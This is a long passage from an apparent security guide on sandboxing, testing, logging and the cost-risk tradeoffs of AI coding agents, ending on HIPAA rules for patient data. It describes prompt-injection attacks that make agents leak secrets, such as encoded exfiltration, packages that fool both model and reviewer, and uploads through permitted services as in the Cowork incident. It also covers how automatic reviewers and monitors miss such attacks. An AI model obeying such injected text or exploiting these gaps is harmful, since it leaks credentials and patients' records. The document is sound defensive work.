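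*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a good way to make the fake secrets. Its test generator makes one for each kind of credential a task needs, such as a database password or an SSH key, and ends it with six random characters. That allows about 2.2 billion endings, so a leaked string can be traced to a single task. The evaluator searches nine output channels for each string and, in tasks with several sessions, records the session where it first appeared. A company should also use a different secret in each location, such as the home folder, the project's `.env` file and an environment variable, so that it can tell from a leak which rule failed.

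The benchmark's secrets begin with CANARY, which makes them easy to find. But a model may guess from this that it is in a test, and a scanner that looks for real key formats may miss them. A real token that the company has already revoked avoids both problems. A simple text search also misses a secret that the agent has encoded, as the prompt in Anthropic's February exercise told Claude to do. The test server should therefore keep everything it receives for a person to inspect.

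Tools that only record what the agent tries to send, like those of Rahman and Kim, are very safe, but they don't test the real network rules. A company can test those rules by letting the agent attempt a real connection, using fake data and the company's own server. The company should test both an address that is not on the allowlist and a second test account on an allowlisted service, because only the second account would reveal a weakness like the one in Cowork.

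Each run then has one of these results:

| What happened | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the planted text | Nothing, so the run has to be repeated |
| The agent read the text and ignored it | The model resisted, but nothing tested the other layers |
| The agent tried to obey and the reviewer refused | The model failed and the reviewer worked |
| A file or network rule blocked the attempt | Only the sandbox prevented a leak |
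| The fake secret reached the test server or account | Every layer failed |

Jarmak recommends checking the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. An agent that keeps the secret but calls a tool it shouldn't use has still crossed a boundary, and a slightly different target might have produced a leak.

Some runs will crash or time out, and how the team counts them can change the result. For example, in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The paper reports results separately with those runs left out, counted as failed attacks, and counted as successful attacks. If the conclusion depends on that choice, the team needs more completed runs.

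### Testing the boundary without a model

Planted instructions don't test the sandbox if the model ignores them all. A script can test it directly by trying to read each fake secret, look up an outside domain, connect to an unlisted host and change a protected configuration file. The script has to start the same way as the agent's own commands, and it should repeat its attempts through programs that a command might start, such as Git, package managers and test runners (OpenAI's examples).

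A failed connection may only mean that the test server was down. The team can rule this out by first running the script outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. The team has to test file-reading tools, MCP servers and hooks separately if the sandbox doesn't cover them.

Jarmak advises testing permitted actions too. With a Git proxy, for instance, tests should confirm that the agent can push to the task's branch but not to the main branch or another repository. The team should repeat these checks whenever a role, permission or tool changes, and repeating them after product updates is also sensible.

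Passing such tests is necessary but can be misleading. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes seven versions of a container system for running coding agents. Separate AI agents attacked each version after it had passed its own scripted escape tests:

| Version | Scripted tests passed | Serious holes found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 of 60 | 4 |
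| 3 | 98 of 98 | 1 |
| 7 (final) | 200 of 200 | 0 |

The successful attacks used holes in what the host shared with the container, including host programs that handled files the agent had written and a model server that would fetch web addresses named in requests. None broke out of the container itself. The attacking agents found no holes in the final version, but that result depends on how good they were. A scripted test can only check for a hole that somebody has thought of, so it is worth asking a person who didn't build the sandbox to attack it, and turning each successful attack into a new scripted test.

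Nguyen's system also checks its code, settings and model files against eight recorded fingerprints before agents start, and does not run if any fingerprint doesn't match. A company can use the same method to make sure the sandbox it runs overnight is the one it tested.

### What a run of clean results proves

Suppose each run leaks with probability $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no leak in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

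$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of n runs produces no leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true leak rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this approximation the rule of three and recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calculates upper limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, bases the number of runs on the claim they need to support. To claim a rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 clean runs.

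The formula is easy to misuse when a test repeats the same scenarios. Anthropic reports 720 failed attempts from Trajectory Labs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, consisting of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. The upper limit would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but if the repeats add no information, $n$ is 72 and the limit is 4.1%. The correct limit for new scenarios of the same kind is between these figures, and the higher figure is the safer one to use.

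*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) makes the same adjustment for a test in which no coding solution lost its passing verdict when rerun under restrictions. The upper limit on the share of solutions affected is 4.95% if every solution counts as independent. If only the 25 underlying tasks are independent, the limit on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%. Similarly, a company that tests 20 places 15 times each has 300 runs, but its limit for a new place could be as high as 14%. The company would learn more by testing more places and wordings than by repeating the same tests.

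The limit also holds only if the team would have noticed a leak. The medical guide addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before addressing how many patients they studied. A team that watches only its web server would record a run that leaked data through DNS as clean.

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until the system is approved and then attacks. This is a realistic concern for coding agents because, as Anthropic points out, the operator of a remote MCP server can change the server's behaviour at any time after a company approves it. In Singh's experiments, continued monitoring that could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 opportunities, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agents carried out.

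### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A developer can improve a defence until it stops every attack in a fixed set, but real attackers can improve their attacks too, as the results with the stronger version of Shade showed.

Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode with Opus 5 came less than three weeks after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result. Willison (2026) describes him as one of the most credible researchers in the field. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%, but they do show that the zero success rate in the Trajectory Labs test applied only to attacks like the ones tested.

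### pikit

*pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit from Tencent that automates much of the work of testing with planted instructions. Testers can freely combine 13 kinds of attack wording, 16 carriers (the material that contains the attack) and different defences. The carriers include web pages, code comments, log files and spreadsheets, and the full list is also a useful checklist. pikit can create real files, such as PDFs, so a test can include the software that extracts their text.

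After each run, pikit's judge decides whether the attack fully succeeded, had a partial effect or failed. Only full successes count towards the attack success rate. The toolkit saves the prompts, the agent's actions and the verdict, so a person can check how the judge reached it.

Ying and colleagues tested pikit on pi, an open-source coding agent, with a model they don't name. They took the nine combinations of wording and carrier that had looked most dangerous in earlier screening and used each with 35 test cases. They then added nine defences, one at a time, all of which work by changing the prompt. Across all the matched runs, the attack success rate fell from 6.00% to 1.69%:

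$$1 - \frac{1.69}{6.00} \approx 71.8\%$$

This relative reduction sounds large partly because it leaves out the starting point. A fall from 60% to 16.9% would give the same percentage. Here the absolute reduction was 4.3 percentage points, and the undefended agent already resisted about 94% of the attacks. Ying and colleagues also compared every defence with the same small baseline of about 19 successful attacks in 315 runs.

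The defences varied widely around the average. The best two, which showed the model examples of attacks or told it which instructions take priority, each let through one of 315 attacks. The two weakest each let through ten. Even for the best two, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 1.5%, assuming independent runs.

Choosing the most dangerous combinations may have exaggerated the improvement. Some of them probably did well in the screening by luck and would have done worse on a second try even without a defence. If the baseline came from the screening runs, part of the 71.8% is due to this effect. Nguyen's experiments show how easily this happens, since three changes to a coding agent beat the original in a first round but none passed a confirmation test on new tasks.

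Ying and colleagues also tried three simple filters on 315 poisoned files and 315 clean ones. The filter for known attack phrases caught none of the poisoned files, the filter for unusual length caught 35, and the filter for repetition caught 56. None of the filters flagged a clean file.

A company can use pikit to generate test cases, but these results don't show how well the company's sandbox works, because the study did not test file or network limits. The company's own report should give the number of attempts and leaks for each layer, with any percentage reduction beside them.

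### What to log

Investigators need to reconstruct what the agent read, what it then did, and why nothing stopped it. That requires several kinds of record:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts | What did the user ask for? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent read and do? |
| Approvals and refusals | Which person, rule or reviewer allowed the action? |
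| Proxy decisions | Where did the data go, and under which account? |
| Sandbox settings and permission mode | Which limits applied at the time? |

Claude Code and Codex can export most of these through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to a central collector. Claude Code's default logs are too sparse for investigating a leak. Anthropic says they leave out prompt text and tool call details unless an administrator turns them on. Without `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, the log may show that a shell command succeeded but not what the command was.

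A project's settings can turn off Claude Code's log export, so administrators should set `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` in the central settings. When Claude Code allows an action automatically, the log often gives the source of the decision only as "config", which can mean a company policy, a developer's personal rule or the current permission mode. Saving a copy of the settings with each run makes it possible to tell which.

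Even a detailed log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that if a planted instruction makes the agent upload a file to a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorised call. The suspicious part is the text the agent read beforehand. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Recording the account used for each upload also helps, because the Cowork incident involved an abnormal account uploading to a normal destination.

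Outside tests, a company can also leave a fake credential in the agent's environment and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert can reveal a theft that looked normal in the log, but it won't detect an attacker who takes only source code.

### Monitoring an agent inside a virtual machine

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for suspicious behaviour. A virtual machine prevents it from monitoring the programs inside. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork appears to EDR software as a single hypervisor process whose contents can't be inspected, and that security teams asked about this when they evaluated the product.

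Anthropic's partial solution is to export a log of what the agent does. In its engineering account, Anthropic describes logs that administrators retrieve afterwards and accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream that can feed a company's existing security tools. But a log of tool calls can't fully replace endpoint detection and response (EDR). If the agent runs a build script that starts ten other programs, the log records the command but not necessarily what each program did.

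A company could install monitoring software, such as endpoint detection and response (EDR), inside the virtual machine, but that software needs broad access and a way to send out its findings, which gives an attacker another target. For most teams, it is better to keep the virtual machine and combine the agent's log with records from a proxy outside it. Giving up the virtual machine to use EDR would not be worthwhile, since EDR had nothing to flag in the agentjacking attack. A company whose rules require EDR on every system may still need to install it inside the virtual machine.

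Endpoint alerts and agent logs work well together. OpenAI uses endpoint alerts to learn that Codex did something unusual, then uses Codex's logs to find out what the user had asked for and what the agent was doing. An AI agent makes the first assessment and passes it to the security team. Such an agent reads the same hostile text that may have fooled the coding agent, so it shouldn't have credentials or open network access.

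### Logs that hold sensitive data

Detailed logs can become a second copy of the data that the sandbox protects. A command may contain a password, and a tool result may contain a patient's record. Logs can still be sensitive when this content is left out. Cowork's logs always include users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders, and error messages from Anthropic's service, which sometimes repeat part of a request. A folder named after a patient would appear in the log. Anthropic also warns that some older versions of its desktop app send content unless an administrator disables this.

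A reasonable compromise is to record commands and destinations in full but omit file contents. The company can remove known secrets at the collector, limit who can read the logs, and delete detailed records sooner than basic ones. The agent must not be able to read or change any of the logs. Claude Code and Cowork both attach the same identifier to everything that follows from one prompt, so investigators can retrieve the records for that prompt without opening the rest.

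### First steps after a suspected leak

The order of the response matters, because an attacker can use a stolen token within seconds and a careless clean-up can destroy the evidence.

1. **Stop the run from outside.** Cut the environment's network connection and pause it, without relying on the agent or deleting anything.
2. **Revoke every token the agent could use.** This includes tokens that don't appear in the log, since a script could have read them without leaving a record. Separate tokens for each session, like Cowork's, make this easier. A company that shares one token among many agents has to interrupt all of them.
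3. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the paused environment, the agent's and proxy's logs, the settings and any memory files. Jarmak recommends keeping the failed workspace with its uncommitted changes and a record of the code version it started from. The team should also copy the page or bug report that may have carried the instruction, before its author can change it.
4. **Establish what was readable.** List the files, environment variables and connected services that the agent could reach, and everything its credentials could open. Logged file reads give only a minimum.

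The agent's account is weak evidence, because the agent may repeat claims from the planted text. Investigators should check the account against the files and the proxy's records. They should also find out which other agents have read the planted text.

If the company can't tell from the logs what data left the sandbox, it should assume that the attacker has everything on the list of data the agent could read. It should also start from that list when deciding whether it must notify patients and regulators.

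## Weighing time saved against the risk of a leak

Sandboxes and automatic reviewers save time mainly by letting a coding agent work without stopping for a person. The companies that make them have published large figures for this, mostly from their own usage and without a proper comparison group. The risk of a leak is harder to measure, so a company has to estimate it from assumptions.

### What the vendors measured

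Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands. Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use with a sandbox in which commands could run freely. Cursor developers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report a smaller effect in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The effect may be smaller because some Cursor users had already let the agent run commands without asking, so there were fewer stops to remove.

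| Result | Who measured it, and on whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 84% fewer permission prompts with Claude Code's sandbox | Anthropic, on its own internal use | Use without the sandbox; no control group described |
| 40% fewer stops with Cursor's sandbox | Cursor, on its own product | Agents without the sandbox; no matching of users described |
| About 200 times fewer stops with Codex's Auto-review | OpenAI, apparently on its own staff | Manual approval |
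| Nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode | Anthropic, across all Claude Code usage | The previous default |
| About 25% more pull requests with auto mode | Anthropic, on Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it | Not stated |

These results can't be multiplied together or ranked, because the 84% is measured against an agent with no sandbox and the 200 times against an agent that already has one.

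The 25% is the only figure about output, and it's the weakest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with other developers or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with other developers, much of the gap may have existed before they used auto mode. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the developers who took up AI tools early were producing far more than their colleagues before they started using them.

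The interruption figures don't measure time saved, but they are more believable, because an automatic reviewer asks people less often. An agent that works for three hours without a question may have spent two of them on the wrong approach. The benefit also depends on how people work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who keeps three or four sessions going at once, so every prompt means switching attention, and one at Gusto who works in 20-minute bursts and mostly wants the prompts gone.

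### More pull requests and less review

He and colleagues had much better data than the vendors. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

The researchers could trace only part of that increase to AI use. They compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The tools weren't assigned at random, and the company didn't limit AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

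Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

This matters for leaks because a person reading the change may be the last check on a secret in an ordinary commit. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about bugs. It is weak evidence about secrets, since a leaked password doesn't break anything and nobody needs to revert the change that contains it.

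AI tools also increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Together, all the generations of tools raised commits (saved changes) by 180%, the number of projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release.

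Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by treating AI output and human work as poor substitutes. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

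Here $X$ is the amount of code from the AI-assisted stage, $H$ is the human work that follows, such as review and testing, and $Y$ is finished output, with all three starting at 1. Doubling $X$ while $H$ stays the same raises $Y$ by only 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by no more than 26%. By this formula, 25% more pull requests would give about 10% more finished software.

The study covers public projects, not internal company software, and neither study compared sandboxes or approval modes. But both suggest that a company shouldn't value auto mode at 25% of its engineers' salaries. If review is the bottleneck, removing permission prompts mostly lengthens the review queue.

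### When developers turn the protection off

Restrictions slow both the agent and the developer, and someone has to maintain them. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, the agent kept retrying blocked commands without asking for the permission it needed. Betts and colleagues fixed most of this by adding the rule that blocked the command to the error message. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

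Developers who get tired of approval prompts can remove the limits. Trębacz and colleagues cite frustration with approvals as a reason Codex users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox enforces nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of the bypass-mode sessions will have run inside a container, where bypass mode is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The share of sessions started in bypass mode may also have fallen since auto mode became the default.

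Other developers keep the prompts but write rules that make them almost useless. According to Anthropic, 5% of Claude Code's command-line users had rules allowing every shell command in June 2026, and another 43% had rules letting an interpreter run any code, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub:

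| Rule in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete any file with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Contact any address with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Push to any Git repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| At least one deny rule of any kind | 1.1% |

People don't normally publish these files, so the sample may lean towards careless developers and personal projects. The `curl` figure is the most worrying for leaks because the command can upload files as well as download them. Carelessness is only part of the cause. UpGuard points out that Claude Code itself offers to save a rule after repeated approvals, and that the proposed rule can cover a command with any arguments.

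Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This approach is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, though it is much less useful against a leak that takes two seconds.

### Four hours or one minute

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions allows a rough estimate of how much time approval prompts take. Of these, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary, and under Auto-review only three stopped for a person.

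Suppose each prompt takes a developer 20 seconds, including the time to notice it and return to other work. Then

$$720 \times 20\text{ s} = 14{,}400\text{ s} = 4\text{ hours}, \qquad 3 \times 20\text{ s} = 60\text{ s} = 1\text{ minute}$$

The 20 seconds per prompt is a guess. Manual approval would take one hour at five seconds per prompt and 12 hours at a minute. The 240-to-one ratio holds for any guess if every prompt takes equally long, but the three that reach a person under Auto-review are probably harder than average. If each takes five minutes, the total is 15 minutes, still a small fraction of the four hours that manual approval would take at 20 seconds per prompt.

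Auto-review also takes time. If each review takes five seconds, again an assumption, the agent waits an hour in total. Nobody has to wait with it, so the delay matters for an urgent fix but hardly at all for an overnight run.

The sandbox saves more time than the reviewer does. Approving all 10,000 actions by hand would take a person nearly 56 hours, and the sandbox removes about 52 of those hours. This overstates the saving, because no sensible product would require approval for every file read, but it does explain why OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first.

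For an unattended run, the number of stops matters more than the seconds each one takes. Manual approval stops the agent about once every 14 actions, compared with about once every 3,300 for auto-review. With manual approval, a job that starts at 10 p.m. would probably be waiting for someone by 10:05. OpenAI warns that these ratios depend on the task and the sandbox, so a team should count its own stops for a week before relying on them.

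### Estimating leaks for four set-ups

A leak through indirect prompt injection needs four things to happen. The agent has to meet hostile text, the model has to obey it, the reviewer has to miss the resulting action, and there has to be an open route out. The expected number of leaks in a year is therefore

$$L = N \times h \times m \times r \times e$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $h$ is the chance that a task brings in hostile text, $m$ is the chance that the model obeys, $r$ is the chance that the reviewer misses the action, and $e$ is the chance that a route is open.

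Every input below is an assumption. The imaginary company runs 10,000 tasks a year, each with 100 actions. Hostile text reaches the model in one task in 1,000, or ten times a year, and the model follows it in one of those ten cases. The miss rates of 85% for a person and 10% for an automatic reviewer are close to those in Anthropic's test with hired testers. The time for approvals is scaled up from the four hours and one minute in OpenAI's snapshot, and the last row adds 100 hours a year for maintaining the allowlist.

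| Assumed set-up | Reviewer misses ($r$) | Route open ($e$) | Leaks per year | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode with an open network | 100% | 100% | 1 | None |
| A person approves each new connection | 85% | 100% | 0.85 | 400 hours |
| An automatic reviewer approves each new connection | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | Under 2 hours |
| An automatic reviewer, plus a short allowlist that nobody can extend during a run | 10% | 5% | 0.005 | About 100 hours |

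In the two middle rows, the route counts as fully open because approval is enough to open it. With a fixed allowlist, a reviewer who makes a mistake still can't add a host.

Manual approval does badly here, taking 400 hours and preventing only 15% of the leaks. People do better when the questions are few and plainly worded, but even if they caught 60% of the dangerous actions, the company would have four times as many leaks as with an automatic reviewer. With the short allowlist and no reviewer, it would have only 0.05 leaks a year.

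The last row also assumes that the reviewer examines commands that run inside the sandbox, as Claude Code's does for most shell commands. Codex's Auto-review doesn't, so the figure for Codex would be 0.05, the same as with no reviewer.

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers because $h$ and $m$ are the same in every row and cancel out when one row is divided by another. Both values could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and they also change over time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans of a public web archive found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would triple the number in a year. Google counted injections whether or not they worked, and web pages are only one of the places where an agent might encounter them.

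### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors is always valid if each is measured in cases where the earlier steps have already happened. The reviewer's factor is then its miss rate on actions from agents that have been fooled. Published miss rates are averages over all test cases, and the text that fools the agent is not an average sample of them.

Suppose hostile texts come in two kinds, again with invented numbers:

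| Kind of text | Share of hostile texts | Model obeys | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Skilful | 10% | 91% | 82% |
| Average | | 10% | 10% |

The averages match the earlier assumptions, and multiplying them gives a 1% chance that a hostile text gets past both the model and the reviewer. The true chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.91 \times 0.82 \approx 7.5\%$$

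With ten encounters a year, the automatic reviewer on an open network would let through 0.75 leaks instead of 0.1, making it barely better than a person clicking "OK".

This example is extreme, but the mechanism is real. Anthropic accepts that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the reviewer, and gives this as its reason for scanning tool results separately. Willison's hypothetical package is a skilful attack that would fool both the model and the reviewer because it looks like a normal step before running the tests.

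A network rule is less exposed to this problem, because the proxy applies the same rule however convincing the text was. In the same example, the fixed allowlist would bring 0.75 leaks down to about 0.04. But the 5% also needs care, because an attacker doesn't pick destinations at random and will prefer a service that most companies permit. In the Cowork incident, the open route was Anthropic's own service, which every installation needed, so the chance of a route was 100% for anyone who had noticed it. For a particular company, $e$ is either zero or one, and the 5% reflects the engineer's uncertainty about which. This makes $e$ the easiest factor to improve, since an engineer can check a short allowlist in an afternoon.

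Strictness also affects whether people use the set-up at all. If the company imposes the fixed allowlist and a quarter of its tasks end up in bypass mode with an open network, the expected number of leaks is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.005 \approx 0.25$$

Nearly all of these leaks come from the quarter in bypass mode. If everyone had used the automatic reviewer with no fixed list, the company would have had fewer leaks, 0.1 a year. On these numbers, the stricter design stops being worthwhile once about one task in ten bypasses it. A company that adopts the stricter design should therefore block bypass mode on any machine with real data, and fix broken builds quickly enough that developers don't look for a way around the restrictions.

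### When a small probability is still too large

Whether the fixed allowlist is worth 100 hours a year depends on what a leak would cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the upkeep comes to $10,000. It prevents 0.095 leaks a year compared with the automatic reviewer alone, so it pays for itself if a leak costs more than

$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{0.095} \approx \$105{,}000$$

For a public code base where the worst outcome is replacing a few tokens, a leak might cost $10,000. The allowlist would then save $950 a year and isn't worth maintaining. If the agent can reach patient records and a leak would cost $5 million, the allowlist saves $475,000 a year. The automatic reviewer is worth using in both cases, because even at $10,000 a leak it saves about $9,000 a year compared with bypass mode and takes under two hours of attention.

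The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to $21,000 if the model obeys half of the hostile texts it encounters, and rises to more than $10 million if it obeys one in 1,000. In the second case, the allowlist would no longer be justified on expected cost alone, even for the patient records.

Relying on that lower estimate is risky because attackers can improve within months, as the stronger version of Shade showed, and a company may learn of the improvement only after a leak. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that the company can't absorb. With an expected cost of $500,000 a year, the company would pay nothing in most years and then $5 million at once. If leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one in five years is $1 - e^{-5L}$, which is 39% with the automatic reviewer alone and 2.5% with the fixed allowlist. Even if the company can afford the loss,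 patients can't regain their privacy once their records have leaked.

Better models don't necessarily reduce the total risk. Anthropic says its safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, but the possible damage has grown because agents get more access as they become more useful. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic reasonably argues that companies also give up more and more by not using such agents. But if a company halves the chance of a leak and doubles the amount of data within reach, its expected loss stays the same.

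Reducing the loss from a leak is often easier than reducing its probability. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto does this by using auto mode for most work but checking each call by hand when a session touches production systems. A company can go further and keep valuable data away from the agent. If the agent in the example works on invented records and holds only a token for one repository, the loss falls from $5 million to something closer to $10,000. This helps even if the guesses about attackers, models and reviewers are wrong, and it adds no approval prompts.

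## Setting up an agent where patient data is held

Keeping valuable data away from a coding agent is hardest at a company whose software exists to handle that data. A health technology company stores patient records in its databases, but copies end up in other places, which a rule that protects only the database doesn't cover. An engineer saves a few real records as test data because a bug won't appear without them. An error log records a failed request along with the patient's name. A receptionist at a clinic pastes a patient's message into a support ticket.

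Access also tends to be broad. Engineers and support staff investigate problems at many clinics, so their accounts and tools can often open records from all of them. An agent that runs under an engineer's account has the same access. The company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again.

Some health companies already use coding agents heavily. Anthropic reports that Doctolib, a European medical booking company, gave Claude Code to its whole development team after a pilot with 30 engineers. Anthropic also reports that League, which builds apps for health plans and care providers, runs autonomous coding sessions overnight.

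### What HIPAA requires

The main American law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. It applies to "covered entities" (health plans, most care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims) and to "business associates" (companies that handle patient information for them). A company that runs booking software for clinics is normally a business associate.

Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, a person's name is protected information when it appears with an indication that a certain clinic treated them. A clinic's appointments table is therefore protected even if it contains no diagnosis.

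HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires reasonable steps to limit the use of patient information to what is needed for a given purpose. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a covered entity's policies must identify which people need access for their jobs, which kinds of information they need, and under what conditions. The exemption for disclosures to a care provider for treatment doesn't cover software repair. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also applies the standard to business associates. A developer's access is therefore a poor starting point for an agent's, because the developer may need to open live records a few times a month, while an agent that fixes code usually needs none.

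The current text of HIPAA's Security Rule (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) requires a company to limit access to the "persons or software programs" that have access rights. A coding agent is a software program, so the company has to decide what it may open, and running it under a developer's account skips that decision. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, and a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient information. If the agent shares the developer's login, nobody can tell from the database log which of them opened a record. Giving the agent its own account solves this with little effort.

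HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, but the current rule remains in effect, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date for final action has slipped from May 2026 to July 2027, and that the government now lists the revision as a "long-term action". LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, explains that agencies expect no action within 12 months on rules listed this way, and that their projected dates are typically aspirational.

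The proposal's content could also change. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association represents makers of health record software, who would have to comply, but it is right that a company can't design for an unnamed standard. A company setting up a sandbox now should follow the current rule.

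### Agreements with model providers

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that prompts and any files Claude reads go to the model's provider whether or not the agent is sandboxed. If Claude reads an error log containing a patient's name, that name leaves the company even when every network rule works.

A model provider that receives patient records in prompts probably counts as a business associate under HIPAA. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) quotes HHS as saying that a cloud company becomes one when a covered entity hires it to create, receive, maintain or transmit electronic patient information. The guidance is older than coding agents, but the description fits such a provider. Encrypting the records doesn't change this. ZwillGen (2016) reports that a cloud company storing encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key, and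 a model provider has to process readable text.

The two companies therefore need a business associate agreement before any patient record reaches the model. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *HHS Releases Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, the agreement must set out the permitted uses of the information and require the provider to safeguard it. The company whose developers use the coding agent should check that the agreement covers it, because terms written for the provider's API may not extend to every product or feature.

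Other services may receive the same text, including the model behind the automatic reviewer, the log collector and any hosted sandbox. Claude Code's cloud sessions normally run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, so the project's files are there too. Organisations can run these sessions on their own infrastructure, but the prompts still go to the model provider.

A new HIPAA Privacy Rule, published on 19 November 2026, affects the timing of these contracts. Hellman (2026) explains in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* that some existing agreements can stay unchanged until as late as 18 January 2028. This applies only to agreements that complied with HIPAA before the rule's publication, so a company signing its first agreement with a model provider now should write it to meet the new rule. Most of the rule concerns patients' access to their records and information sharing between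 organisations that care for them, and it doesn't give software developers wider access.

### De-identified and synthetic records

HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't restrict the use of information that no longer identifies anyone, so a company can give it to an agent. HHS accepts two methods of de-identification. In "expert determination", a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and documents the analysis. Under "Safe Harbor", the company removes 18 kinds of identifier, and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

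Safe Harbor works badly for an appointments system because it removes everything except the year from any date directly related to a patient, and developers can't reproduce a scheduling bug with only the year of an appointment. It also removes IP addresses, web addresses and device numbers, which are common in error logs.

Free text is harder to clean because the company has to remove any listed identifier it can recognise, wherever it appears, and medical notes are often ambiguous. For example, HHS notes that "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. Replacing a patient number with a hash (a code computed from the number) isn't enough if the computation uses no secret key, because the recipient may be able to recover the original number.

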